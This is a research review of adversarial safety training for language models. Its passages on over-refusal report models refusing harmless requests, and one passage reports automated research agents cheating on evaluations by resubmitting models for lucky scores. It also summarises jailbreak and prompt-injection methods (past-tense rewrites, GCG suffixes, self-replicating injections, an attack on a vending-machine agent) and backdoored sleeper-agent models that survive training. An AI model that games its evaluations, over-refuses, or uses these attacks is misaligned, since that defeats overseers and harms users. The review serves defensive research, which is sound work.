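The experiment trained the model on examples of good behaviour written by the agent, not on discovered jailbreaks. The tests used plain harmful requests and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Both sets of questions came from the same two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and XSTest. The results show that an agent can restore refusals with few resources, but they don't show how well the repaired model would resist a jailbreak. Restoring a behaviour the model once had may also be easier than teaching it to recognise new attacks.

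### How later fine-tuning can undo safety training

Safety training can wear off when someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose, whether or not the new training examples are harmful. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in their own tests that purely harmless examples could weaken the safety of chat models. Filtering out harmful data doesn't prevent this.

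*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights, so that a modest change can disrupt it. Pretraining also uses far more data than safety training, so further fine-tuning may pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour. LoRA doesn't prevent this, because a new adapter can change the model's output without altering any original weight.

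*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) corrects the new adapter after training. It needs no extra data, only the model's weights from before and after its developers turned it into a safe chat model.

1. Subtract the earlier weights from the later ones in each layer. The difference, $V$, shows how that training changed the layer.
2. Multiply the new adapter's change $\Delta W$ by $C=VV^{T}/\|V\|_F$, where $\|V\|_F$ is the overall size of $V$. This emphasises the parts of $\Delta W$ that lie in the directions where $V$ is strongest.
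3. Compare the result with the original $\Delta W$. If they point in sufficiently different directions, use $C\,\Delta W$ in that layer. Otherwise, keep $\Delta W$.

Correcting only some layers preserves more of the new skill. Llama 2 7B needed corrections in about 11% of layers and Llama 3 8B in up to 35%. After Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples and applied the correction, its answers to harmful requests had an average harmfulness score of 1.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 is safest. But $V$ includes all the changes that turned a text predictor into a chat assistant, and only some of them concern safety. The harmfulness score is also weak evidence of how the model handles disguised requests.

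*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes two other methods, which act during fine-tuning. SaLoRA tries to preserve the model's internal activations on safety-related prompts, and AsFT keeps each training step close to a direction associated with safety. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that restricting weight changes often fails when developers teach a model to reason, because that takes longer training and larger changes. Developers usually repeat safety training afterwards.

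Li and colleagues also found that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks at another. Developers who add a skill to a jailbreak-trained model therefore need to test the combined model, even if they trained the skill as a separate adapter and left the safety adapter unchanged.

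## What AI developers report from their own models

Most experiments so far have used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, which researchers could attack and retrain freely. The companies behind the most widely used models can spend far more on the same methods, but they publish less about them and often compare one commercial release with the next instead of testing the effect of a single change.

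### Earlier work at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft relied heavily on a red team when it prepared Phi-3, a family of small open models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) calls the process a "break-fix" cycle. The developers collected safety data, fine-tuned the model, ran benchmarks and gave it to the red team, whose findings shaped the data for the next round. The cycle covered single prompts and longer conversations.

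Google DeepMind automated more of the search for attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes programs that plant instructions in material such as an email and keep revising them to make Gemini leak a user's private information. The company fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on such scenarios to ignore the planted instruction and carry out the user's request. The attacks then succeeded less often, but attacks adapted to the new model could still succeed.

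### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI has described the largest effort of this kind. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) covers an early version, in which an attacker trained by reinforcement learning looked for prompt injections that worked on the company's browser agent. The attacker found a new class of attack, and OpenAI updated the model and the safeguards around it. *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a much stronger attacker, which took about as much compute to train as some of the company's largest post-training runs.

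GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI trained it by self-play, as in the academic co-training systems, but against a varied group of defender models instead of one. Each training scenario has a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can control and what counts as success. GPT-Red might control a banner on a web page, the body of an email, part of a local file or the output of a tool. It earns a reward for causing a valid failure. The defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so a defender can't do well by refusing everything.

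GPT-5.6 did not take part in this game. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training. The company keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that users can't access the attacking skills it learned.

### GPT-Red compared with human attackers

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in unfamiliar settings by recreating a prompt-injection contest from outside research, with scenarios and goals that differed from those in its training. Against GPT-5.1, an older model, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts or how much time each side had. A program that can make thousands of attempts could win such a contest without writing better individual attacks.

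GPT-Red also broke a deployed AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation, where it could see which tools the agent called. It then used the resulting attacks on the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth more than $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

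In another test, GPT-Red tried to make a coding agent leak sensitive data in ten scenarios kept out of its training. It succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5 did when OpenAI prompted that model to act as the attacker, and it used fewer tokens. This suggests that GPT-Red's success came partly from its special training, not only from starting with a capable model.

### What changed in GPT-5.6

OpenAI's main results are for GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6. The table also includes a figure from The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* for GPT-Red's strongest attacks.

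| Test | Earlier model | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest direct-injection benchmark | Six times as many failures | Rate not given |
| "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks | Over 95% succeed (GPT-5.1) | Under 10% succeed |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Higher, but exact rate not given | 0.05% succeed |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Over 90% succeed (an older GPT-5) | Under 23% succeed |

The earlier model in the first row is GPT-5.5, according to The Hacker News (2026). A sixfold reduction could mean a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, which would affect users very differently. An early version of GPT-Red discovered the "Fake Chain-of-Thought" class of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored above 97% on several tests of indirect injections in web browsing and developer tools.

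The 0.05% figure means about one attempt in 2,000 succeeded. OpenAI averaged over all of GPT-Red's attempts in scenarios kept out of training, and such an average is a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed by trying repeatedly or picking the best attacks. This averaging probably explains why the rate is so low even though more than a fifth of the strongest attacks may still work.

GPT-5.6 was tested on new scenarios, but against an attacker it had already faced, GPT-Red. In SEAS, the final defender resisted the original attacker but was still vulnerable to the newest one. OpenAI doesn't report testing the finished GPT-5.6 against a version of GPT-Red trained further against it, and such an attacker might succeed more often than 0.05% of the time. The company does say that continued self-play has uncovered new threats to existing models.

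*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports one such threat, which appeared in September. GPT-Red found injections that made agents copy the malicious instruction into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI, which compared the injections to a computer worm, saw them only in simulations and plans to train future models against them.

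It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in other ways, and OpenAI has not published results for a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.5 doesn't show how a model performs without this kind of training either, because OpenAI has used GPT-Red's predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.3. The sixfold reduction therefore reflects both the stronger attacker and everything else that changed in four months.

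OpenAI says that the model's normal capabilities did not decline and that it used dedicated tests to check for over-refusal. It gives no scores for these checks. It also does not publish the training attacks, a figure for the compute used, or results from outside attackers against GPT-5.6. The human red-teamers in the contest attacked GPT-5.1.

### How far GPT-Red's results apply to jailbreaks

All of these figures concern prompt injection. A model can often resist an injection by working out where an instruction came from, because a command inside a web page has no authority. That doesn't help with a jailbreak, where the model has to judge whether the user's own request is harmful. A model could therefore become very good at ignoring commands in web pages without getting any better at resisting jailbreaks.

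Success is also easier to define for many prompt injections than for jailbreaks. A program can check whether an agent uploaded a file or changed a price, but deciding whether a jailbreak succeeded usually requires a judge. Self-play at OpenAI's scale would give an attacker many opportunities to exploit that judge's mistakes.

GPT-Red's weaknesses also matter for jailbreaks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that it is weak at multi-turn attacks and has limited reach against injections hidden in images. OpenAI plans to keep using human testers for both. Self-RedTeam, which trained on single prompts, also gained little protection against multi-turn jailbreaks.

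GPT-Red's design choices, such as using many defenders, stating what the attacker controls and rewarding defenders for finishing the task, are the parts most likely to carry over to jailbreaks. OpenAI has not reported jailbreak results that would test whether they do.

### A3: from one bad answer to a fine-tuned model

Anthropic has published experiments that cover jailbreaks, though mostly on small open models. They automate both the search for failures and the repair of the model. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts with a single example of unsafe behaviour and tries to fix the underlying problem.

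1. The agent proposes a hypothesis about what made the prompt work, then varies its topic or structure to form new hypotheses. It sees how often the earlier ones caused failures or needless refusals.
2. For each hypothesis, it generates 20 harmful prompts and 20 harmless versions with the harmful part replaced.
3. It uses most of the hypotheses for training and validation, and sets aside about a tenth that differ clearly from the others as a held-out test.
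4. It trains a LoRA adapter on a mixture of harmful prompts, harmless prompts and ordinary data. After each attempt it adjusts the mixture and settings, such as the adapter's rank and the learning rate.

Zhang and colleagues tested A3 on Qwen2.5-7B with "nesting" jailbreaks, which combine several simple tactics in one prompt. The goal was a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on capability tests, and as few needless refusals as possible. A3 reduced failures and outperformed a simpler method that generated ten times as many prompts as it needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst answers, and trained the model on corrected versions of those answers. The simpler method left a failure rate of 19% on the validation prompts and 12.7% on the held-out hypotheses.

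The lower rate on the held-out prompts shows that different prompts aren't necessarily harder. A3 also generated the test prompts itself. Zhang and colleagues used outside benchmarks to test A3's repairs of sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily) and political bias, but not its jailbreak repair, so there is little evidence that that repair works on attacks from other sources.

The agent has to choose settings for each model. When the researchers used settings chosen for Qwen to train Llama 3.1 8B against sycophancy, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this drop by making 85% of the training data ordinary examples, but safety then improved only slightly. Zhang and colleagues recommend including safety data in a model's general post-training instead of adding it afterwards.

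### Agents that choose the training method

A3 adjusts one training recipe, while later work at Anthropic also let agents choose the recipe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of unwanted behaviour to reduce, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started from a survey of published methods and shared their results as they went.

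For each attempt, an agent described its method in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model then read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied behaviour from a stronger model. Each approved method was used to train a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program tested the trained model and returned only its scores, so the agents never saw the test questions.

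The target for jailbreaks was Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The agents tried to improve its results on three kinds of attack: noise-like suffixes, role-play personas and rewritten requests. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed on test $b$:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.8 closes two thirds of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each test, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 30% of the gaps, its overall score is 62%, while the ordinary average is 70%. If it fails to improve on one test, its overall score is zero.

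The best of about 150 methods closed 67% of the gap for jailbreaks. The agents mostly combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the internal direction that a model uses to represent refusal. Partway through, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation, which proved more effective. The typical training set had about 900 examples, and methods that used more data did not score higher.

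For each of the ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not known about. For jailbreaks, this was StrongREJECT, with an unfamiliar attack family and a different way of grading answers. The chosen jailbreak method also helped a second model, with 7 billion parameters. These are better tests than A3's because the attacks came from outside the system, but the attacks were still fixed and nobody had adapted them to the trained model.

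Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for the jailbreak method and four other methods. All five still passed the capability check because the test was too small to reliably distinguish a drop of that size from chance.

### Why the agents needed several benchmarks

Chen and colleagues also ran three teams of agents on jailbreaks, giving each team only one benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. But when the researchers tested each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks it had not been optimised for, the average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

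Optimizing for a single benchmark also rewarded over-refusal. On StrongREJECT, methods that exceeded the limit on refusing harmless requests closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for methods that stayed within it. One model answered only 6% of harmless requests. An agent given only the safety score would have chosen methods that exceeded the limit.

The same conflict appeared in a week-long run on GLM-4-32B, a larger open model, where agents worked on ten safety problems together. The best acceptable version closed 22% of the gap on a combined score. Another version reached 48% but refused too many harmless requests. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

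### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the behaviours. The participants had up to eight hours to develop each idea, which the team then implemented and tested in the same way as the agents' methods. The best of seven human ideas for jailbreaks closed about 10% of the gap, a result the agents passed after 14.5 hours.

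This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas. They could see the result of each attempt and improve on it, while the people submitted a proposal and couldn't revise it. The agents' score is also the highest of about 150 noisy measurements, so it is somewhat too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct.

The agents' cost advantage is clearer. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost $290 for 14.5 hours, not counting the GPUs, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

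Starting agents from human ideas did not help either. In seven runs, each of the five agents began with a different human idea. The teams tried a wider range of methods at first, but they lost this advantage within about 20 attempts and soon settled on one family of methods, much as attackers settle on one tactic.

A monitor found 39 cases of cheating by agents among 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model hoping for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal it in their written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

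### A test on an unfinished Claude model

The experiment closest to commercial practice used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, had to improve it by creating training data. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours, and the best used about 2,400 examples. In simulated conversations designed to provoke ten kinds of failure, the model trained on those examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

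This test started from a known checkpoint, unlike OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5, so the researchers could measure what the new training data added. But the agent optimised for the same audit that produced the final score, while Anthropic's production training had broader aims. The result combines all ten kinds of failure, with no separate figure for jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Such training could weaken them, as other fine-tuning has weakened safety training.

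## Overfitting to the attacks that were found

A model trained on discovered jailbreaks can overfit to them, learning to resist those attacks and similar ones but remaining vulnerable to others. The attack success rate then falls sharply for the attack families used in training and much less for the rest. For example, AdvGRPO cut the rate by 93% on WildGuardTest but by only 39% on the DAN prompts.

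Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, describe the problem as a gap between two averages:

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)\big]\qquad\qquad R_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the highest loss an attacker can cause by making small changes to prompt $x$. Developers want the first average to be low because it covers every prompt people might write, weighted by the probability $q$ of each prompt and answer. Training lowers the second average, which covers only the $n$ prompts in the dataset. A stronger search finds changes to those prompts that cause higher loss, but it doesn't reach prompts that are unlike all of them.

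Overfitting can have several causes, which leave different signs.

| Cause | Sign | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The search covered few tactics | Tactics missing from training still work | Search for more tactics |
| The model learned surface features of the attacks instead of the harmful intent | It refuses harmless prompts with those features and answers harmful prompts without them | Vary the wording and add benign look-alikes |
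| Training ran too long on a fixed set | An earlier version of the model resists new attacks better | Stop earlier or replace old attacks with new ones |

### Training against one kind of suffix

In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika and colleagues describe their training method R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which generates attacks only with GCG. Because GCG is slow to build a suffix from scratch, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them during training. At each of 500 training steps, it picks eight attacks, runs five steps of GCG on them against the current model, and trains the model to refuse the updated attacks. Every 50 training steps, it restarts a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied.

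Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with R2D2. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had conventional safety training. Every attack tested also succeeded less often on the R2D2 model than on Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but no R2D2 training. The reduction was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a language model rewrites the whole request. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that training might need several different kinds of attack.

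*MixAT* compares R2D2 with the reverse experiment, in which Zephyr-7B was trained on persuasive rewrites of harmful requests but not on suffixes. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Training attacks | GCG suffixes | Persuasive rewrites | Human-written jailbreaks | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 0% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% |
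| Persuasive rewrites | 55.0% | 2.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |

Each model became highly resistant to the attack it was trained on. But training on suffixes cut the success of rewrites by only about a quarter, and training on rewrites cut the success of suffixes by about a third. This is strong evidence that a narrow search can cause overfitting, because resistance was weaker against the other attack whichever one was used for training.

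The size of the gap depends on the attack and the test. PAIR also rewrites requests, but it succeeded against R2D2 only 7.5% of the time in *MixAT*'s tests. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* reports a 40% success rate for the same attack and model.

### Learning the form of a request

R2D2 also overfitted to the grammar of its training requests, most of which were commands, such as those beginning "Tell me". *Efficient Adversarial Training* reports that the model refused harmless commands too, including a request for a story. The model answered when the same request was phrased as a polite question. Polite wording also got it to answer a dangerous request.

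One test for overfitting to the wording of the training commands uses 40 harmless requests written in the same style. *MixAT* reports that R2D2 answered 30% of them, while the undefended model answered all of them. R2D2's pool of suffixes could not prevent this overfitting, because it varied only the text after the request, not the request's wording.

The problem did not show up on MMLU, a standard ability test, where R2D2 scored 56.1% and the undefended model scored 56.2%. Developers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user, but they run attacks with it. R2D2 could therefore refuse most commands in a conversation and still get a normal MMLU score. Developers can avoid this mistake by using the template in both kinds of test.

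### The past-tense gap and the cost of closing it

Models can also fail when a harmful request is simply put in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They allowed 20 rewrites per request and counted an attack as successful if at least one rewrite drew a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4.

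The success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. Extra attempts explain only part of the increase, because a single rewrite succeeded on 57% of requests. The rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 23% to 98% for R2D2. Questions about the future worked less well, reaching 61% against GPT-4o and 5% against Claude. These models are now about two years old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

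A comparison between two OpenAI models shows that developers can block a known attack without fixing the wider weakness. With a stricter judge, GCG suffixes developed against another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but 1% of those to the newer GPT-4o. Rewording requests as past-tense questions succeeded on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o.

Past-tense questions worked almost every time on hacking and fraud, but less often on harassment and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests on the last two subjects often contain words that signal harm, which may be enough to trigger a refusal. If so, the models were partly relying on vocabulary to recognise harm.

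Adding past-tense examples to the training data closed the gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with the same refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They kept those examples fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the training data.

| Past-tense examples in the mixture | Success of past-tense attacks | Refusal of borderline harmless requests |
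|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The 2% mixture contained about 19,300 ordinary conversations, compared with about 920 in the 30% mixture. More ordinary data reduced over-refusal, but a quarter of the attacks still worked with the mixture that produced the fewest needless refusals. None of the mixtures included harmless questions about the past written to match the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues' results with matched examples suggest that such questions would reduce over-refusal more efficiently than ordinary conversations.

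The training also came after the weakness was discovered, and the test used the same kind of rewrite. The result shows that a model can learn to refuse past-tense requests from a few hundred examples, but not that those examples would help against a new grammatical change.

### Training for too long on the same data

Adversarial training can also overfit when the attack method stays the same. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained image classifiers on four datasets and found that overfitting to the training set greatly reduced adversarially trained classifiers' accuracy on new images under attack. Ordinary classifiers, by contrast, can usually train for a long time without getting worse on new images.

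Rice and colleagues found that stopping training earlier could match the gains from almost all the recent improvements to adversarial training. They also tried several other standard remedies for overfitting, such as altering the training images to add variety, but none of them alone did significantly better than stopping earlier.

Their result concerns new images under a familiar type of attack, whereas R2D2 failed against new types of attack. Training time may affect both, but the evidence for language models is thinner. *Efficient Adversarial Training* capped its losses so that training would not push them too far. When Hu and colleagues removed the caps from this method, robustness improved, so limiting training doesn't always help.

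Developers can check for this overfitting by saving the model at several points during training and testing each version on a family of attacks held out of training. If they use that family to choose the final version, they need another held-out family to estimate how well that version works.

### When training hides a behaviour

If a search misses a weakness, training may make that weakness harder to find. To study this, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Backdoors are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. In one case, described in *Latent Adversarial Training*, the trigger was any sign that the year was 2024.

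According to the 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately. They then behaved well in tests but could still misbehave when the trigger appeared.

Suppose a backdoored model misbehaves whenever it sees the year 2024, and sometimes by accident when it sees other dates. A search that never tries 2024 finds only the accidental cases. Training on them teaches the model that other dates are not the trigger, but it still misbehaves when it sees 2024. The next search finds nothing, so developers may conclude that the model is safe.

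Later studies partly confirm this result and partly reverse it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, a 2026 study of image classifiers, provides some of the strongest support. The researchers searched backdoored classifiers for alternative triggers, then trained the classifiers to correctly label images containing them. On one dataset, attacks still succeeded more than 95% of the time for three kinds of backdoor and two types of classifier, even when they used the triggers from that training. The researchers explain that many triggers can activate the same backdoor, so training against one leaves others for a new search to find. Results on other datasets were inconsistent.

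*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports the opposite for language models. The researchers planted a backdoor that made the model reproduce a fixed key exactly, and later fine-tuning on ordinary coding tasks removed it without using the trigger. They point out two differences from *Sleeper Agents*. Their backdoor had little in common with the later training data, and they counted only an exact copy of the key as a success. A small change to the model could spoil an exact copy, while *Sleeper Agents* looked for a short phrase or any code with a security flaw.

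*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training away one backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B could remove others. The effect grew quickly with the share of training examples that contained the known trigger, then levelled off. The researchers propose planting backdoors on purpose and removing them, in the hope that any planted by an attacker will disappear too. Their method relies on knowing one real trigger, which the search in *Sleeper Agents* lacked.

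Together, these studies show that adversarial training can leave a hidden behaviour intact, but doesn't always. They are indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because researchers planted the behaviours deliberately, whereas most jailbreak weaknesses arise by accident.

### Evidence that protection can spread

A model trained on a narrow set of attacks can still resist attacks outside that set. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained five models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes cut attack success by at least 30% in every experiment. Training Vicuna-7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes, compared with 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes.

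They also studied a simplified transformer that solves regression problems, with altered data points standing in for suffix tokens. They proved an upper limit on its error under attack. The part of that limit that depends on suffix length is proportional to

$$\frac{M_{\text{test}}^{2}}{M_{\text{train}}^{4}}$$

where $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the suffix lengths in training and testing. The value is 1 for training on 10 and testing on 100, and it is also 1 for training on 20 and testing on 400. Doubling the training length therefore covers suffixes four times as long. In the real models, GCG's success rate followed this pattern closely, but the success rates of two other suffix attacks followed it only on some models.

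Fu and colleagues also tested attacks that use no suffix. DeepInception places the harmful request inside layers of fiction.

| Suffix length in training | PAIR on Vicuna | PAIR on Qwen2.5 | DeepInception on Vicuna | DeepInception on Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84% | 71% | 76% | 89% |
| 5 tokens | 53% | 20% | 39% | 0% |
| 20 tokens | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 tokens | 55% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

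Training on suffix attacks stopped the fiction attack completely, although the two kinds of attack have little in common on the surface. It also helped against PAIR, but training on longer suffixes gave no further protection, and roughly half of the PAIR attacks on Vicuna still worked. More training on one family of attacks therefore won't necessarily stop the attacks that still work from another.

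A more recent result is harder to reconcile with overfitting. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects some of a model's attention heads and learns how strongly to scale each one. It blocked 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when the training data also included human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes. Training on human-written jailbreaks alone gave 98.3%, and training on GCG suffixes alone gave 97.2%. All four versions refused between 10% and 12% of the prompts in an over-refusal test.

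In *WildTeaming at Scale*, by contrast, 58% of WildJailbreak attacks still worked after training on plain harmful requests. The training method may explain some of this difference. *AttentionSwitch* only rescales components the model already has, so the model may be less able to learn features specific to one attack. The test attacks also differed. A model can do well on average and still have a weakness that an adaptive attack would exploit.

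Rapid Response's filter also blocked most unseen variants of known tactics, but it had at least one example of each tactic. Overall, the evidence suggests that protection often extends to variations of a known attack and sometimes to quite different attacks, with no reliable way to predict which attacks it will cover.

### The argument that rare behaviour can still be prompted

Some researchers doubt that any amount of this training can be enough. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue from four premises that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back.

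1. The model is a mixture. Its text probabilities combine those of an unsafe component, $P_-$, and a safe one, $P_+$, so that $P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$. The weight $\alpha$ may be tiny but is greater than zero.
2. The components remain distinguishable. However long a text from the unsafe component becomes, each new sentence adds, on average, at least $\beta$ to the logarithm of how much more probable that text is under $P_-$ than under $P_+$.
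3. The unsafe component stays unsafe. On a scale from −1 (worst) to 1 (best), its average behaviour score is no higher than some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt.
4. The attacker can write a long enough prompt, and the model's weights don't change in response.

A prompt works as evidence about which component is producing the text. For some prompt $s$ of $n$ sentences, the odds in favour of the unsafe component become at least

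$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta n}$$

If $\alpha$ is one in a million and $\beta$ is 5, the odds in favour of the unsafe component are about 3 to 1 after three sentences and about 485 to 1 after four. If training reduces $\alpha$ to one in a billion, five sentences still give odds of 72 to 1, so the attacker needs only one or two more sentences to offset making the behaviour a thousand times rarer.

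Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences can bring the model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, for any positive $\epsilon$. Generating $N$ answers and keeping the safest adds only $(\log N)/\beta$ sentences, which is less than one sentence for 100 answers when $\beta$ is 5. A fixed safety instruction before the user's prompt helps more, because the attack has to grow in proportion to its length.

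Researchers tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat, using prompts written by a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable. The original model became mostly disagreeable within a few sentences, close to the length they had estimated.

The first premise is easy to satisfy, since any set of probabilities can be split into two parts. The third is much stronger, because a model can give every possible text some tiny probability without containing a component that stays harmful after every prompt. If training removed that component, the theorem would no longer apply.

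Current training doesn't seem to remove harmful abilities completely. *Latent Adversarial Training* used several methods to make models forget dangerous knowledge of biology and cyberattacks. Retraining on two examples, up to 20 times, then recovered much of it. On average, this closed 75% of the gap to the original model's score, or 60% if the forgetting had used the paper's own technique. But retraining changes the weights, so this experiment doesn't show that a prompt could recover the same knowledge.

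The second premise may fail in a real conversation. After several hostile messages from a user, a safe model can predict more of them without becoming hostile itself. Further hostile messages are then weaker evidence for the unsafe component. Wolf and colleagues recognise that $\beta$ could shrink as the prompt grows. They say that a version of their result still holds if $\beta$ shrinks slowly enough, though the attacker would then need a longer prompt.

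The proof also doesn't show that the prompt is easy to find. It builds the prompt by sampling from the unsafe component, which nobody can extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues used a fine-tuned copy as a substitute, but users of a closed model can't make one. Their framework scores only the next sentence, so it doesn't show that a model would complete a long harmful task. It also doesn't account for a separate filter that can block prompts or answers.

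The argument is therefore a good reason not to treat a low success rate as proof that a behaviour has gone. Training can still stop many attackers by making a working prompt harder to find. However, Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback may make unsafe behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out. They estimated that $\beta$ was about five times higher in the safety-trained model than in the same model before that training.

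### Perturbing the model instead of the text

Developers can train against disturbances inside the model, which don't depend on the wording of any particular attack. In the formula below, $f$ turns a prompt into internal activations and $g$ turns those activations into output probabilities:

$$\min_{\theta}\;L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

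The perturbation $\delta^*$ is the change, within a size limit, that maximizes the probability of a harmful answer $\tilde y$. The model then learns to give the safe answer $y$ despite it. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the input token embeddings, while latent adversarial training perturbs activations in deeper layers, where the model may represent the meaning of a request more directly.

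The embedding version takes ten small steps to find each perturbation. *Efficient Adversarial Training* reports that one weight update takes 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2. Without the perturbations, the same fine-tuning did not make Gemma, a small Google model, more robust. Models that resisted perturbed embeddings also tended to resist GCG. The correlation was 0.99, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that it came from only four models.

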